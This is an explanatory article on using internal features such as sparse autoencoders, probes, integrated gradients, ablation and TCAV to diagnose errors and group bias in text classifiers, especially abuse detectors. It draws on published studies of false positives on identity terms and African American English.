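# Using internal features to diagnose errors and bias in text classifiers

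## Text classifiers, their errors, and what an internal feature is

A text classifier is a model that assigns a label, or a probability for each label, to a piece of text. Companies use classifiers to sort reviews into positive and negative (sentiment analysis), and online platforms use them to find abusive posts (part of content moderation). Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute a label using millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. Some researchers search those numbers for internal features, which are patterns that respond to a recognisable property of the text, such as anger. They use these features to find out why a classifier makes mistakes and why it works less well for some groups of people than for others.

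Suppose someone writes on a neighbourhood forum, "I'm furious. The landlord saw my headscarf and suddenly the flat was gone. It's disgusting that people here still treat Muslims like dirt." The post reports discrimination and abuses nobody, but an abuse detector scores it 0.83 out of 1 and the forum hides it. The author asks why. Replying that the score was above 0.5 is accurate but doesn't explain why the post scored so high. Pointing to the word "disgusting" is more helpful, but it leaves open whether "Muslims" contributed as much to the score, and whether "disgusting" would also get a restaurant review hidden. An explanation that helps the author or the forum must identify which property of the post raised the score and whether the score would have fallen without it. Somebody must then judge whether that property is a proper reason to hide a post.

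Detectors make mistakes of this kind. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of hostility in online communities that argue about AI, compared a toxicity detector's output with human labels. The detector flagged 32 of the 654 posts that people had marked non-toxic. Of these, thirteen criticised AI products or companies in profane or strong language, and three reported harassment by the other side.

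### From a post to a decision

A classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In the most widely used networks today, each layer recomputes a token's list using the lists for other tokens, so "dirt" in "treat like dirt" gets different numbers from "dirt" in a gardening tip. The numbers at any one layer are the model's activations. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) examine a typical small classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. It is built on the language model BERT and has 768 activations for every token.

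The last step condenses the text into a single vector *h* and turns it into a probability for each label *c*:

$$p(c \mid \text{text}) = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot h + b_c)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k \cdot h + b_k)}$$

Training sets the weights $w_c$ and the offsets $b_c$. The news classifier picks the label with the highest score. In abuse detection, the platform usually acts if the probability of "abusive" reaches a threshold, say 0.5.

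The people who choose that threshold are often not the ones who trained the model. The same score can also cause different harms depending on how it is used. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, consider a model that gives high toxicity scores to any comment containing the word "gay". If a website deletes every comment above the threshold, people who want to use the word are at a disadvantage. If moderators use the scores to decide which comments to review first, comments containing the word may appear sooner, while other people's comments are delayed.

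A badly placed threshold can cause many errors even when the model scores texts fairly well. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services during 2024. One test set mixed implicit hate speech, some of it machine-written, with harmless text. Google's Perspective API gave a hateful example a higher score than a harmless one about 83% of the time. At the threshold in use, it still missed 75% of the hateful examples and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. The threshold probably caused some of those misses, and inspecting the model's internals would not reveal that.

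Developers can build a text classifier from a language model in several ways. They can fine-tune the model, which means adjusting its weights on labelled examples and adding a final layer like the one above. They can leave the model unchanged and train a small classifier, called a probe, on its activations. Or they can prompt a general-purpose model to label the text. One prompt in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) offers four options, from "Not toxic" to "Very toxic", and asks for a single letter. The probability of the answer letter can then serve as the score, and the wording of the prompt becomes part of the classifier. Guard models are a hybrid, because they are language models fine-tuned to write out a safety verdict.

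An explanation of one system may not hold for another. The Annenberg School for Communication reports that Neil Fasching and a colleague compared seven systems, including dedicated moderation services and general-purpose models, and found "dramatic inconsistencies" on identical content. The systems disagreed more for some demographic groups than for others.

### Counting errors by group

A false positive is a harmless post that the classifier flags, and a false negative is an abusive post that it misses. The invented counts below are for a classifier run on posts by two groups of users.

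| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-abusive posts | 900 | 180 |
| of which flagged (false positives) | 45 | 45 |
| Abusive posts | 100 | 20 |
| of which missed (false negatives) | 20 | 2 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 25% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 76.5% |

Accuracy over all 1,200 posts is 90.7%, but worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, is 76.5%. The detector wrongly flags 45 posts in each group, but a harmless post from Group B is five times as likely to be flagged as one from Group A. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, measure this kind of disparity by dividing a group's false positive rate by the overall rate. For this detector, the overall rate is 90 in 1,080, or 8.3%, so Group B scores 3.0. When they applied the measure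 to five moderation services, seven of nine identity groups scored above the baseline. The exceptions were text about straight people and text about Christians.

Similar numbers of false positives and false negatives can hide very different error rates. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports 118 false positives and 120 false negatives among 4,000 online comments, and interprets the similar counts as a sign that the model doesn't favor either kind of error. But only 316 of the comments were toxic, so the model wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless comments and missed 38% of the toxic ones.

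Accuracy by group can also mislead. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. It was more accurate on tweets in African American English (94.3%) than on tweets in what they call White-aligned English (87.5%). But among tweets that the annotators had not labelled "offensive", it gave that label to 46.3% of the African American English ones and 9.0% of the others. The 94.3% and 46.3% figures together imply that annotators must have labelled at least seven in eight of the African American English tweets "offensive", so a model that applied the label freely would usually match them.

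For this reason, it is safer to define groups by both label and attribute, and to treat harmless tweets in African American English as a separate group. With the table split this way, the worst group is Group B's non-abusive posts, at 75%. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) describes a review of 56 studies of hate speech detection, of which only 35.7% fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias.

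### Three causes of a wrong label

Error rates show where a classifier fails but not why. The classifier could have misjudged the landlord post for at least three reasons, and each needs a different fix.

The word "Muslims" might be a spurious cue, a property that goes with a label in the training data but doesn't justify it. Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, gave the classic demonstration with a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. It gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. They then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles containing the identity terms that were over-represented in toxic comments. The spread of false positive rates across terms shrank by 29%, while the model's overall ability to rank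 toxic comments above harmless ones barely changed. Adding the same number of random passages did not shrink the spread, which is convincing evidence that the imbalance in the data, and not merely a shortage of data, produced much of the bias.

Over-reliance is a different fault, in which a classifier gives too much weight to a relevant feature. Fury and disgust are relevant to abuse because abusive posts are often angry, but a classifier over-relies on negative emotion when it treats it as settling the label whatever the context. *Beyond Accuracy* describes its model's false positives as comments with strong emotional or political wording but no harassment. Erasing the emotion signal, as one might with an identity term, would make the detector miss real abuse. The model has to weigh the signal against who is angry at whom, and about what.

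The third possibility is a mistaken training label. Perhaps annotators marked similar complaints as abusive and the model learned to reproduce their labels. To test how far labels depend on what annotators know, Sap and colleagues asked workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone, scoring "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. For tweets in African American English, the average was 0.55, but it fell to 0.44 among workers who had been told the likely dialect. Three quarters of the workers described themselves as White, and some may have adjusted their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower figure can't be assumed correct. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same dialect penalty in classifiers trained on each of five sets of Twitter data.

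Labels in the test data can also be wrong, so an apparent classifier error may be the annotator's mistake. When Kerrigan and colleagues gave five doctoral students a tool for exploring the news classifier, some of them found features with high error rates where the model's apparent mistakes looked reasonable. They could not tell from the short snippets shown whether the model or the label was wrong.

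The causes can also combine. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists the mix of people who comment, labellers' prejudices and how researchers sample comments as possible sources of the same skewed scores. For example, a dialect word may be a spurious cue because annotators mislabelled the tweets that contained it.

### The same bias in current systems

Newer models make fewer of these errors, but they still make some. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) ran five openly available systems on HateCheck, a challenge set. A challenge set is a collection of test examples written to separate a proper reason for a label from a misleading one. HateCheck includes the harmless "We fought hard for queer rights" and the hateful "That's only natural for a queer like you". The systems wrongly flagged between 26% and 61% of 973 harmless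 English texts that resemble harmful ones, including counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and casual profanity.

Recent guard models produced both the best and the worst of those figures. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of the harmless cases and missed 9% of a set of hateful statements that contain no slurs. PolyGuard missed under 1% of the hateful statements but flagged 61% of the harmless cases. On a measure that does not depend on a threshold, the two models ranked hateful cases above harmless ones 84% and 87% of the time, respectively. An older type of fine-tuned toxicity classifier did so 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Individual human annotators reached an accuracy of 99%, averaged over the two kinds of case.

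These rates are a poor guide to errors on ordinary traffic, because the test's designers wrote the cases to be confusing. The guard models were also built for a different job, screening requests to chatbots. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety-detection systems, though they tested none of its products. But other studies found results in the same direction. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, gave text in African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of text in Standard American English. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Google's text moderation service flagged 385 of 400 examples about Jewish people, though only 200 were toxic.

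Some systems give a reason along with the flag. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examined Llama Guard 3, a guard model that outputs a hazard category, on posts containing three slurs. Annotators had sorted the posts into reclaimed and derogatory uses. The model put nearly everything it flagged under "hate", and the spread of categories was much the same for both kinds of use. Such a category restates the verdict without identifying what in the post produced it, so it wouldn't answer the landlord post's author.

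### Highlighted words and internal features

The most familiar kind of explanation highlights the input words that raised the score. One such method, SHAP, assigns each token a share of the score. Hartmann and colleagues used it to study commercial services and concluded that they frequently rely on group identity terms such as "black". SHAP has the advantage of requiring only the ability to send queries, but it needs many of them. For two of the services, the analysis took two weeks of continuous requests.

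If SHAP highlights "disgusting" in the landlord post, it would very likely highlight the same word in "you are disgusting". The highlight does not show whether the model is responding to an insult, to the author's distress, or merely to a word it has memorised. Kerrigan and colleagues argue that single tokens may be too granular for a higher-level understanding of a model. An internal feature can cover "disgusting", "revolting" and "sick of this" together, and its activation can differ between two uses of one word if the model distinguishes them. Features can also be used to study many posts at once, for example to measure how often the detector flags harmless posts in which a disgust feature is active.

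Using internal features requires access to the model's activations, which commercial services generally don't provide. Researchers also have to decide what each feature represents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), a study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, sets two requirements for such an interpretation: the concept must reliably be present when the feature is active, and changing the feature must change the model's behaviour in the way the interpretation predicts. A feature that meets only the first requirement may accurately indicate what is in the text without affecting the model's decision.

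### Neurons, directions, probes and sparse autoencoders

The activations for one token at one layer form a vector *x* of *D* numbers. The simplest candidate for an internal feature is a neuron, which is one of those numbers. A more general candidate is a direction, which is a vector *v* that also has *D* numbers and whose strength at that token is the dot product $v \cdot x$. A neuron is the special case in which *v* picks out one coordinate.

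A linear probe learns a direction, *w*, from labelled examples. Given texts that people have marked as angry or calm, training chooses *w* and *b* so that $w \cdot x + b$ is high for the angry ones. A probe therefore finds only what someone thought to look for. If it succeeds, it shows that the activations carry information about anger, but it does not show that the classifier uses that information. In this field, "probe" can refer either to the classifier under study, such as a probe for "abusive", or to a tool for studying a classifier, such as a probe for "angry".

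Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. The idea rests on two hypotheses that Templeton and colleagues adopt: that networks represent concepts as directions, and that they squeeze in more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. An SAE tries to undo the squeezing. Its first half, the encoder, computes the activity of each of *F* units, where *F* is much larger than *D*:

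$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a unit is either off or active to some positive degree. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of directions, one per unit:

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_i$$

If only two units were active on the token "disgusting", one at strength 4 and the other at strength 1, the rebuilt vector would be the fixed offset plus four times the first unit's direction plus the second's. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average over many tokens of

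$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{dec}_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, which pushes the network to represent each token with few units, and a larger λ leads to fewer. The factor $\lVert W^{dec}_i \rVert$, the length of a unit's direction, stops the network from avoiding the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions to compensate. Kerrigan and colleagues enforce sparsity with a simpler rule that allows exactly 8 of their 6,144 units to be active on any token.

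Researchers hope that each unit stands for one idea, but nothing in the equations guarantees it. The reconstruction is also incomplete. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million units, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. No feature captures the remaining variance. Researchers still disagree about how far to trust SAE features.

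### From tokens to a whole text

Each of these features has a value for every token, but the label applies to the whole post. Someone has to choose how to turn the token values into one value for the post, and that choice affects what an explanation can show. If a disgust feature has strength 6 on "disgusting" in the middle of a ten-token post and 0 on every other token, the maximum over tokens is 6 and the mean is 0.6. In a hundred-token post, the mean would be 0.06. Using only the last token gives 0.

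Kerrigan and colleagues use the maximum when they plot a feature against the model's predictions. The maximum catches a brief signal in a long text, but it cannot distinguish one outburst from a page of them. The mean can make that distinction, though it dilutes a single slur in a long, otherwise polite message.

Reading the last token makes most sense for language models that process text from left to right, because only the final token's activations can draw on the entire post. Even if the disgust feature is zero there, the model may still have used the disgust, since later layers may have combined it into another feature, such as one for hostile messages in general. If a classifier bases its decision on the last token, a feature that was strongly active in the middle of the post may not have affected that decision. A pooled list of features therefore better describes what the model represented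 somewhere in the text than what influenced the score.

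## How a decision is attributed to internal features

A feature's influence is easiest to calculate at the final layer, because the score there is a sum. With only two labels, "abusive" and "not abusive", the prediction depends on the difference between their scores. Let *w* and *b* be the weights and offset for "abusive" minus those for "not abusive". The difference in scores is then $s = w \cdot h + b$, and the probability of "abusive" is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which is above 0.5 when *s* is positive.

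An SAE trained on *h* splits it into a fixed offset, a few active units and an error term for whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, keep that error term in their calculations instead of discarding it. Substituting the split into the score gives

$$s = \underbrace{b + w \cdot b^{dec}}_{\text{bias}} + \sum_i \underbrace{f_i \,(w \cdot d_i)}_{\text{activation} \times \text{weight}} + \underbrace{w \cdot \epsilon}_{\text{remainder}}$$

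where $f_i$ is the activity of unit *i*, $d_i$ is its decoder direction and $\epsilon = h - \hat{h}$ is the error. Nothing here is an approximation.

Suppose someone posts, "I'm shaking with rage. The clinic turned my mother away because she's Sikh." In this invented case, the bias term is −1.5, the remainder is +0.1 and three features are active.

| Feature | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Probability without it | Probability with it alone |
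|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 3.0 | 0.6 | +1.8 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Mention of a religious group | 2.0 | 0.6 | +1.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Report of injustice | 2.0 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.83 | 0.12 |

The terms add up to 1.0, a probability of 0.73, so a forum with a threshold of 0.5 hides the post. The report of injustice lowers the score, but not by enough. ("Alone" means that the bias and the remainder stay and the other two features go to zero.)

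Changes in probability don't add up the way contributions to the score do. Removing the anger feature lowers the probability by 0.42 and removing the group-mention feature lowers it by 0.28, but removing both lowers it by 0.61, less than the sum of 0.70.

### Gradients and ablation

A feature in an earlier layer affects the score through further calculations, so it has no fixed weight. The gradient $\partial s / \partial f_i$ can be used instead. It is the rate at which the score changes when feature *i* changes slightly and the other features at that layer stay the same. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's activation estimates the feature's contribution, and one backward pass through the model is enough to estimate the contribution of every feature. When the features feed directly into a linear final layer, the gradient is the weight, so the estimate is exact. TCAV uses the same kind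 of gradient, but along a direction that represents a human-chosen concept.

The gradient-based estimate fails where the model's response levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so the estimate gives *x* no credit, although setting *x* to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. If an abuse detector's response to anger levelled off in this way, the estimate would give anger no credit for the scores of the angriest posts.

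Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $f'$, such as all features off, to the actual values $f$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (f_i - f'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\left(f' + \alpha (f - f')\right)}{\partial f_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by 2 gives the correct answer, 1. The attributions always add up to the difference between the actual score and the baseline score, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. For the clinic post, the score with all three features off is −1.4, and the three attributions add 2.4 to give the actual score of 1.0.

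Sundararajan and colleagues developed integrated gradients, a method that attributes predictions to inputs such as words and pixels. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) extended the method to units inside a network. In a sentiment classifier for reviews, most units contributed to either positive or negative sentiment, not both, and some captured negation. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje then proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) that the extended formula is equivalent to integrated gradients computed directly on the hidden layer, which is much simpler to run.

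Ablation measures a feature's effect instead of estimating it. The researcher sets the feature to zero, reruns the rest of the model and records how far the score falls. Each feature needs its own run, so researchers often use gradients to pick candidates and ablate only those. Marks and colleagues found that the simple gradient estimate was accurate for most SAE features but too low in the earliest layers, where averaging over ten steps improved it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared gradient predictions with real ablations in four combinations of language model and SAE. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of change 91–97% of the time.

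### Necessary and sufficient features

A feature is necessary for a decision if removing only that feature changes the decision. It is sufficient if the decision stays the same when all the other features are removed. In the clinic example, anger and the group mention are each necessary for the flag, because removing either one lowers the probability below 0.5. Only anger is sufficient, because the probability is 0.60 with anger alone and 0.45 with the group mention alone.

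Whether a feature is necessary or sufficient depends on the threshold. If the forum lowered the threshold to 0.4, the group mention would become sufficient and would no longer be necessary. If the forum raised it to 0.7, anger would no longer be sufficient. An explanation that calls a feature "decisive" is therefore incomplete unless it states the threshold.

These are also facts about a single post. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) defines global versions. A property is globally sufficient for a label if the label applies whenever the property is present, and globally necessary if the property is present whenever the label applies. Negative emotion is neither sufficient nor necessary for abuse in this sense. Offensive jokes and stereotypes can be abusive without it, and a sentence saying that a group is oppressed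 contains it without being abusive. The paper describes over-reliance as a classifier learning that such a property is globally sufficient when it isn't. The clinic post alone can't establish that the classifier has learned this about anger. If anger's activation were 2 instead of 3, anger alone would give only 0.45.

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) linked necessity and sufficiency to different kinds of false positive in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*. Their method works on words in the input, not on internal features. To estimate how necessary "women" is in "I hate women", they blank out random sets of words that include it, fill the gaps using a language model tuned on harmless posts, and measure how often the classifier stops labelling the text hateful. To estimate sufficiency, they keep "women", replace random sets of the other words in the same way,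 and measure how often the hateful label remains.

Across six classifiers trained on three datasets, high sufficiency scores for the words "women" and "Muslims" in openly hateful sentences from HateCheck generally went with false positives on harmless mentions of the group. In one classifier trained to detect hate speech, the sufficiency of "women" was 0.29 and that of "Muslims" was 0.81. The classifier flagged 2% of neutral or positive sentences about women and 78% of those about Muslims.

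Classifiers with low necessity scores tended to make a different error, which was flagging hostility that wasn't aimed at a protected group. The classifier with the lowest scores flagged 37% of a set of hostile remarks about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower", while the one with the highest scores flagged none. This link is less consistent than the one for sufficiency. Two classifiers had the same necessity score for "women", 0.82, but one flagged 15% of insults aimed at individuals and the other 61%. The second was trained on labels for abuse in general, so its flagging of personal insults isn't clearly a mistake.

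Classifiers with similar importance scores for a word can differ in how sufficient that word is for their decisions. Two of the classifiers had almost the same average SHAP score for "Muslims", 0.39 and 0.37, but their sufficiency scores were 0.82 and 0.41. The first flagged 78% of the harmless mentions, and the second flagged 22%.

The same definitions apply to internal features, but the results may differ from those for input words. Replacing "Sikh" with "late" in the clinic post would probably switch off both the group feature and the injustice feature, because the sentence would no longer describe discrimination. Ablating the group feature at the final layer leaves the injustice feature unchanged.

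### Redundancy and interactions

The clinic example is simple because the effects of its features add up. Suppose instead that the model has separate features for rage and disgust, both strongly active, and a later layer adds 1.8 to the score if at least one of them is active. Removing either feature alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.31. Ablating one feature at a time would therefore give each an importance of zero, and a reader could wrongly conclude that negative emotion played no part.

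Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish an OR gate, where either part is enough to produce the output, from an AND gate, where the output needs both. Removing one part at a time reveals both parts of an AND gate but neither part of an OR gate. Starting with everything off and restoring one part at a time reveals both parts of an OR gate but neither part of an AND gate. Removal tests whether a part is necessary and restoration tests whether it is sufficient, so using only one of them will miss some structures. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) recommends combining the two.

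Real models do contain redundancy. GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, components that move information between tokens, do much of the work. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects added up. For two components with separate effects $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ and joint effect $\delta_{12}$, the interaction is

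$$I_{12} = \delta_{12} - \delta_1 - \delta_2$$

In the rage and disgust example, it is 1.8 − 0 − 0 = 1.8. Testing every pair of features takes a lot of compute, so Gong and colleagues remove a known set of components and rank the others by how much their importance grows. This method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

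Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backup components switch on in response to damage. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect, and many other components pushed steadily against those neurons, in proportion to their signal. Removing the neurons therefore also removes the opposing push, which looks like repair. Whether backups switch on or opposition stops, the fall in the score after an ablation can understate the feature's contribution.

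AND-type interactions cause a different problem because attribution methods divide the credit for them differently. For example, a detector might respond to anger only when a group is also mentioned, with an output equal to the smaller of the two activations. If the group mention has strength 1 and anger has strength 3, the output is 1. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the group mention because it limits the output. The Shapley method, on which SHAP is based, assigns half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use this function as an example, concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". Ablation assigns each feature a credit of 1 because removing either reduces the output to zero, so the total credit is twice the output. An explanation of what caused the flag should therefore name the combination of features.

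### The remainder and the "off" value

In the clinic example the remainder is only 0.1, so the named features account for nearly all of the score. If anger had contributed 0.6 and the remainder 1.3, the score would still be 1.0, but without the remainder it would drop to −0.3 and the post would stay up. The flag would then depend on something the SAE had failed to capture, and a chart of only the three features would not show this.

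In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, which introduced ClassifSAE, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) test whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) preserves a classifier's decisions. They replace the classifier's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and count how often the label stays the same. With 20 features from an ordinary SAE, the label stayed the same for 89% to 98% of texts, depending on the language model. Even when this rate is high, the SAE may reconstruct a particular group of texts badly, such as posts in one dialect.

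The remainder also affects how to measure an ablation. Some researchers subtract a feature's contribution and keep the error term. Others run the model on the rebuilt activations, and must then compare against the rebuilt score, here 0.9 instead of 1.0. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the second method on an image classifier. Suppressing a feature across the whole image lowered the correct label's score by an average of just 0.098 over eight features. The error from using the wrong starting score could easily be larger than an effect that small.

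Ablation also requires choosing a value to replace the feature's activation. Zero is a natural choice for an SAE unit, which is inactive on most tokens, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is arbitrary for a neuron or a direction. The main alternatives are the feature's mean over some set of texts (mean ablation) and its value on another, randomly chosen text (resample ablation).

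The choice of replacement value can reverse a conclusion. If anger has an average activation of 0.5 across all posts, setting it to that average gives the clinic post a probability of 0.38, and anger is still necessary. In a forum for complaints, the average might be 2.5. Setting anger to that value gives a probability of 0.67, so the post stays hidden and anger no longer counts as necessary. Both results are correct, but the first compares the post with an ordinary post and the second compares it with an ordinary complaint.

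The replacement value used in an ablation can also do damage of its own. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish the loss of what the component conveyed about the text ("deletion") from the harm done when the replacement conveys something false or puts the model in a state it never met in training ("spoofing"). To limit spoofing, they use the constant that harms the model least as the replacement. For the median component on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, the effect measured this way was 11% of the zero-ablation effect and 33% of the mean-ablation effect, so most of what those two methods measured was spoofing. Ablation can therefore overstate a component's importance through spoofing or understate it through redundancy, and the two errors won't reliably cancel.

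### One text or the average over many

Someone whose post was hidden needs to know what affected that post, but a developer usually wants to know which features matter in general. Le Bail and colleagues distinguish a feature's global effect, averaged over all texts, from its conditional effect, averaged over the texts where it is active.

Suppose a feature for a small religious group is active in 1% of posts, and switching it off changes the label of 40% of those posts, for a global effect of 0.4%. A feature for exclamation marks that is active in half of all posts and changes the label of 1% of those has a global effect of 0.5%. Ranking by global effect would put the exclamation marks first, although the religious feature matters far more to the people whose posts it is active in. The conditional effect, which is measured only on posts where the feature is active, is usually a better guide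 for studying unequal treatment, ideally calculated separately for harmless posts.

With zero ablation, the global effect is the conditional effect multiplied by the share of texts where the feature is active, because switching off an inactive feature does nothing. This does not hold for mean ablation, which turns the feature on slightly in every text where it was off.

Conditional effects can be modest too. In the tests by Le Bail and colleagues, removing one feature of an ordinary SAE changed the label in 2% to 16% of the texts where that feature was active, depending on the language model. Redundancy may explain some of the low figures.

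### Present in the activations but unused

A probe can find a property that the classifier does not use. If the weight on the injustice feature in the clinic example were 0 instead of −0.3, a probe would detect the feature as well as before, but the feature would have no effect on the score, and the post would get 0.83. A developer who relied on the probe would wrongly think the detector used the feature.

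In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the properties that probes can find in it. They trained a probe for a grammatical property, erased the direction it had found, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common answer. Then they checked whether BERT could still predict words. A probe identified the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but erasing that information left word prediction accuracy almost unchanged (94.0% before and 94.2% after). Erasing basic parts of speech cut it from 94% to 62%, while erasing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the loss in word prediction accuracy. BERT may have used phrase boundaries at an earlier layer, so the result shows only that it didn't need them after the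 layer where they were erased.

More recent work finds the same gap among SAE features. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ranked SAE features in Google's Gemma 2 model by how closely they aligned with a truthfulness probe, and again by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked highly in both changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for an equal number that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random ones.

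Probes and ablations can disagree partly because a probe learns from whatever varies together in ordinary texts, whereas an ablation changes one thing by itself. If angry posts usually contain exclamation marks, a probe for anger may partly respond to the exclamation marks. When Guo and colleagues used probes to predict the effects of ablations, the predicted direction was right only 17–35% of the time. Some of the misses may have been predictions of no change rather than of the wrong direction, because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for a feature that was active only earlier. How a probe is trained can also matter. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), probes trained without a penalty on large weights decoded their target but picked directions that failed when the researchers intervened on them. Probes trained with the penalty came close to the directions that interventions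 had identified.

A model may use information that a probe fails to detect. In a vision model that counts objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer activations that affected the answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the activations for the same image regions, but changing those activations no longer affected the answer.

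Some text classifiers, including some abuse detectors, are probes on a language model's activations. A feature that is active in a post and has a large weight in the probe affects the flag, even if it would not affect the text the language model generates. An explanation of the flag should therefore attribute the probe's score to features. An ablation that measures changes in the language model's own answers would explain a different decision.

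## Testing abuse detectors for reliance on emotion and sentiment

The attribution methods described so far start from features that someone has already found in a model. A developer who suspects that an abuse detector mistakes anger for abuse may not have found a feature for anger, but can easily write some angry sentences. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which starts from such examples. They developed it for image classifiers, to test, for example, whether stripes matter to the label "zebra". In 2022 and 2023, researchers at the National Research Council Canada used TCAV to test whether abuse detectors rely on negative sentiment and emotion.

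### From example sentences to a score

The developer collects some texts that express the concept and some random texts for comparison, runs both sets through the detector, and records the activations at one layer. The developer then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, as in ordinary linear probing. The classifier's weight vector, which points from the random texts towards the concept texts, is the concept activation vector (CAV), written $v_C$.

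To find out whether the detector uses the concept, the developer takes a text *x* with activations $f(x)$ and calculates how fast the label's score rises as the activations move in the direction of the CAV:

$$S_C(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(f(x) + \epsilon v_C) - h(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v_C$$

Here *h* is the rest of the model, which turns activations into a score for the label (before the conversion to a probability). The quantity $S_C(x)$ is a directional derivative. If it is positive, a small step towards the concept makes the label more likely for that text. The TCAV score is the share of texts in a set *X* for which this happens:

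$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X : S_C(x) > 0\}|}{|X|}$$

A score of 1 means that a step towards the concept raises the label's score for every text, and a score near 0 means that the step almost always lowers it. A direction with no consistent effect should score about 0.5.

Any two sets of texts produce a CAV, even if both are random, so a high score can arise by chance. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random sets, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of an image classifier, "dotted" got a high score for zebras, and the test correctly rejected that result. Other researchers compare the concept's scores with those of fake concepts made from random examples.

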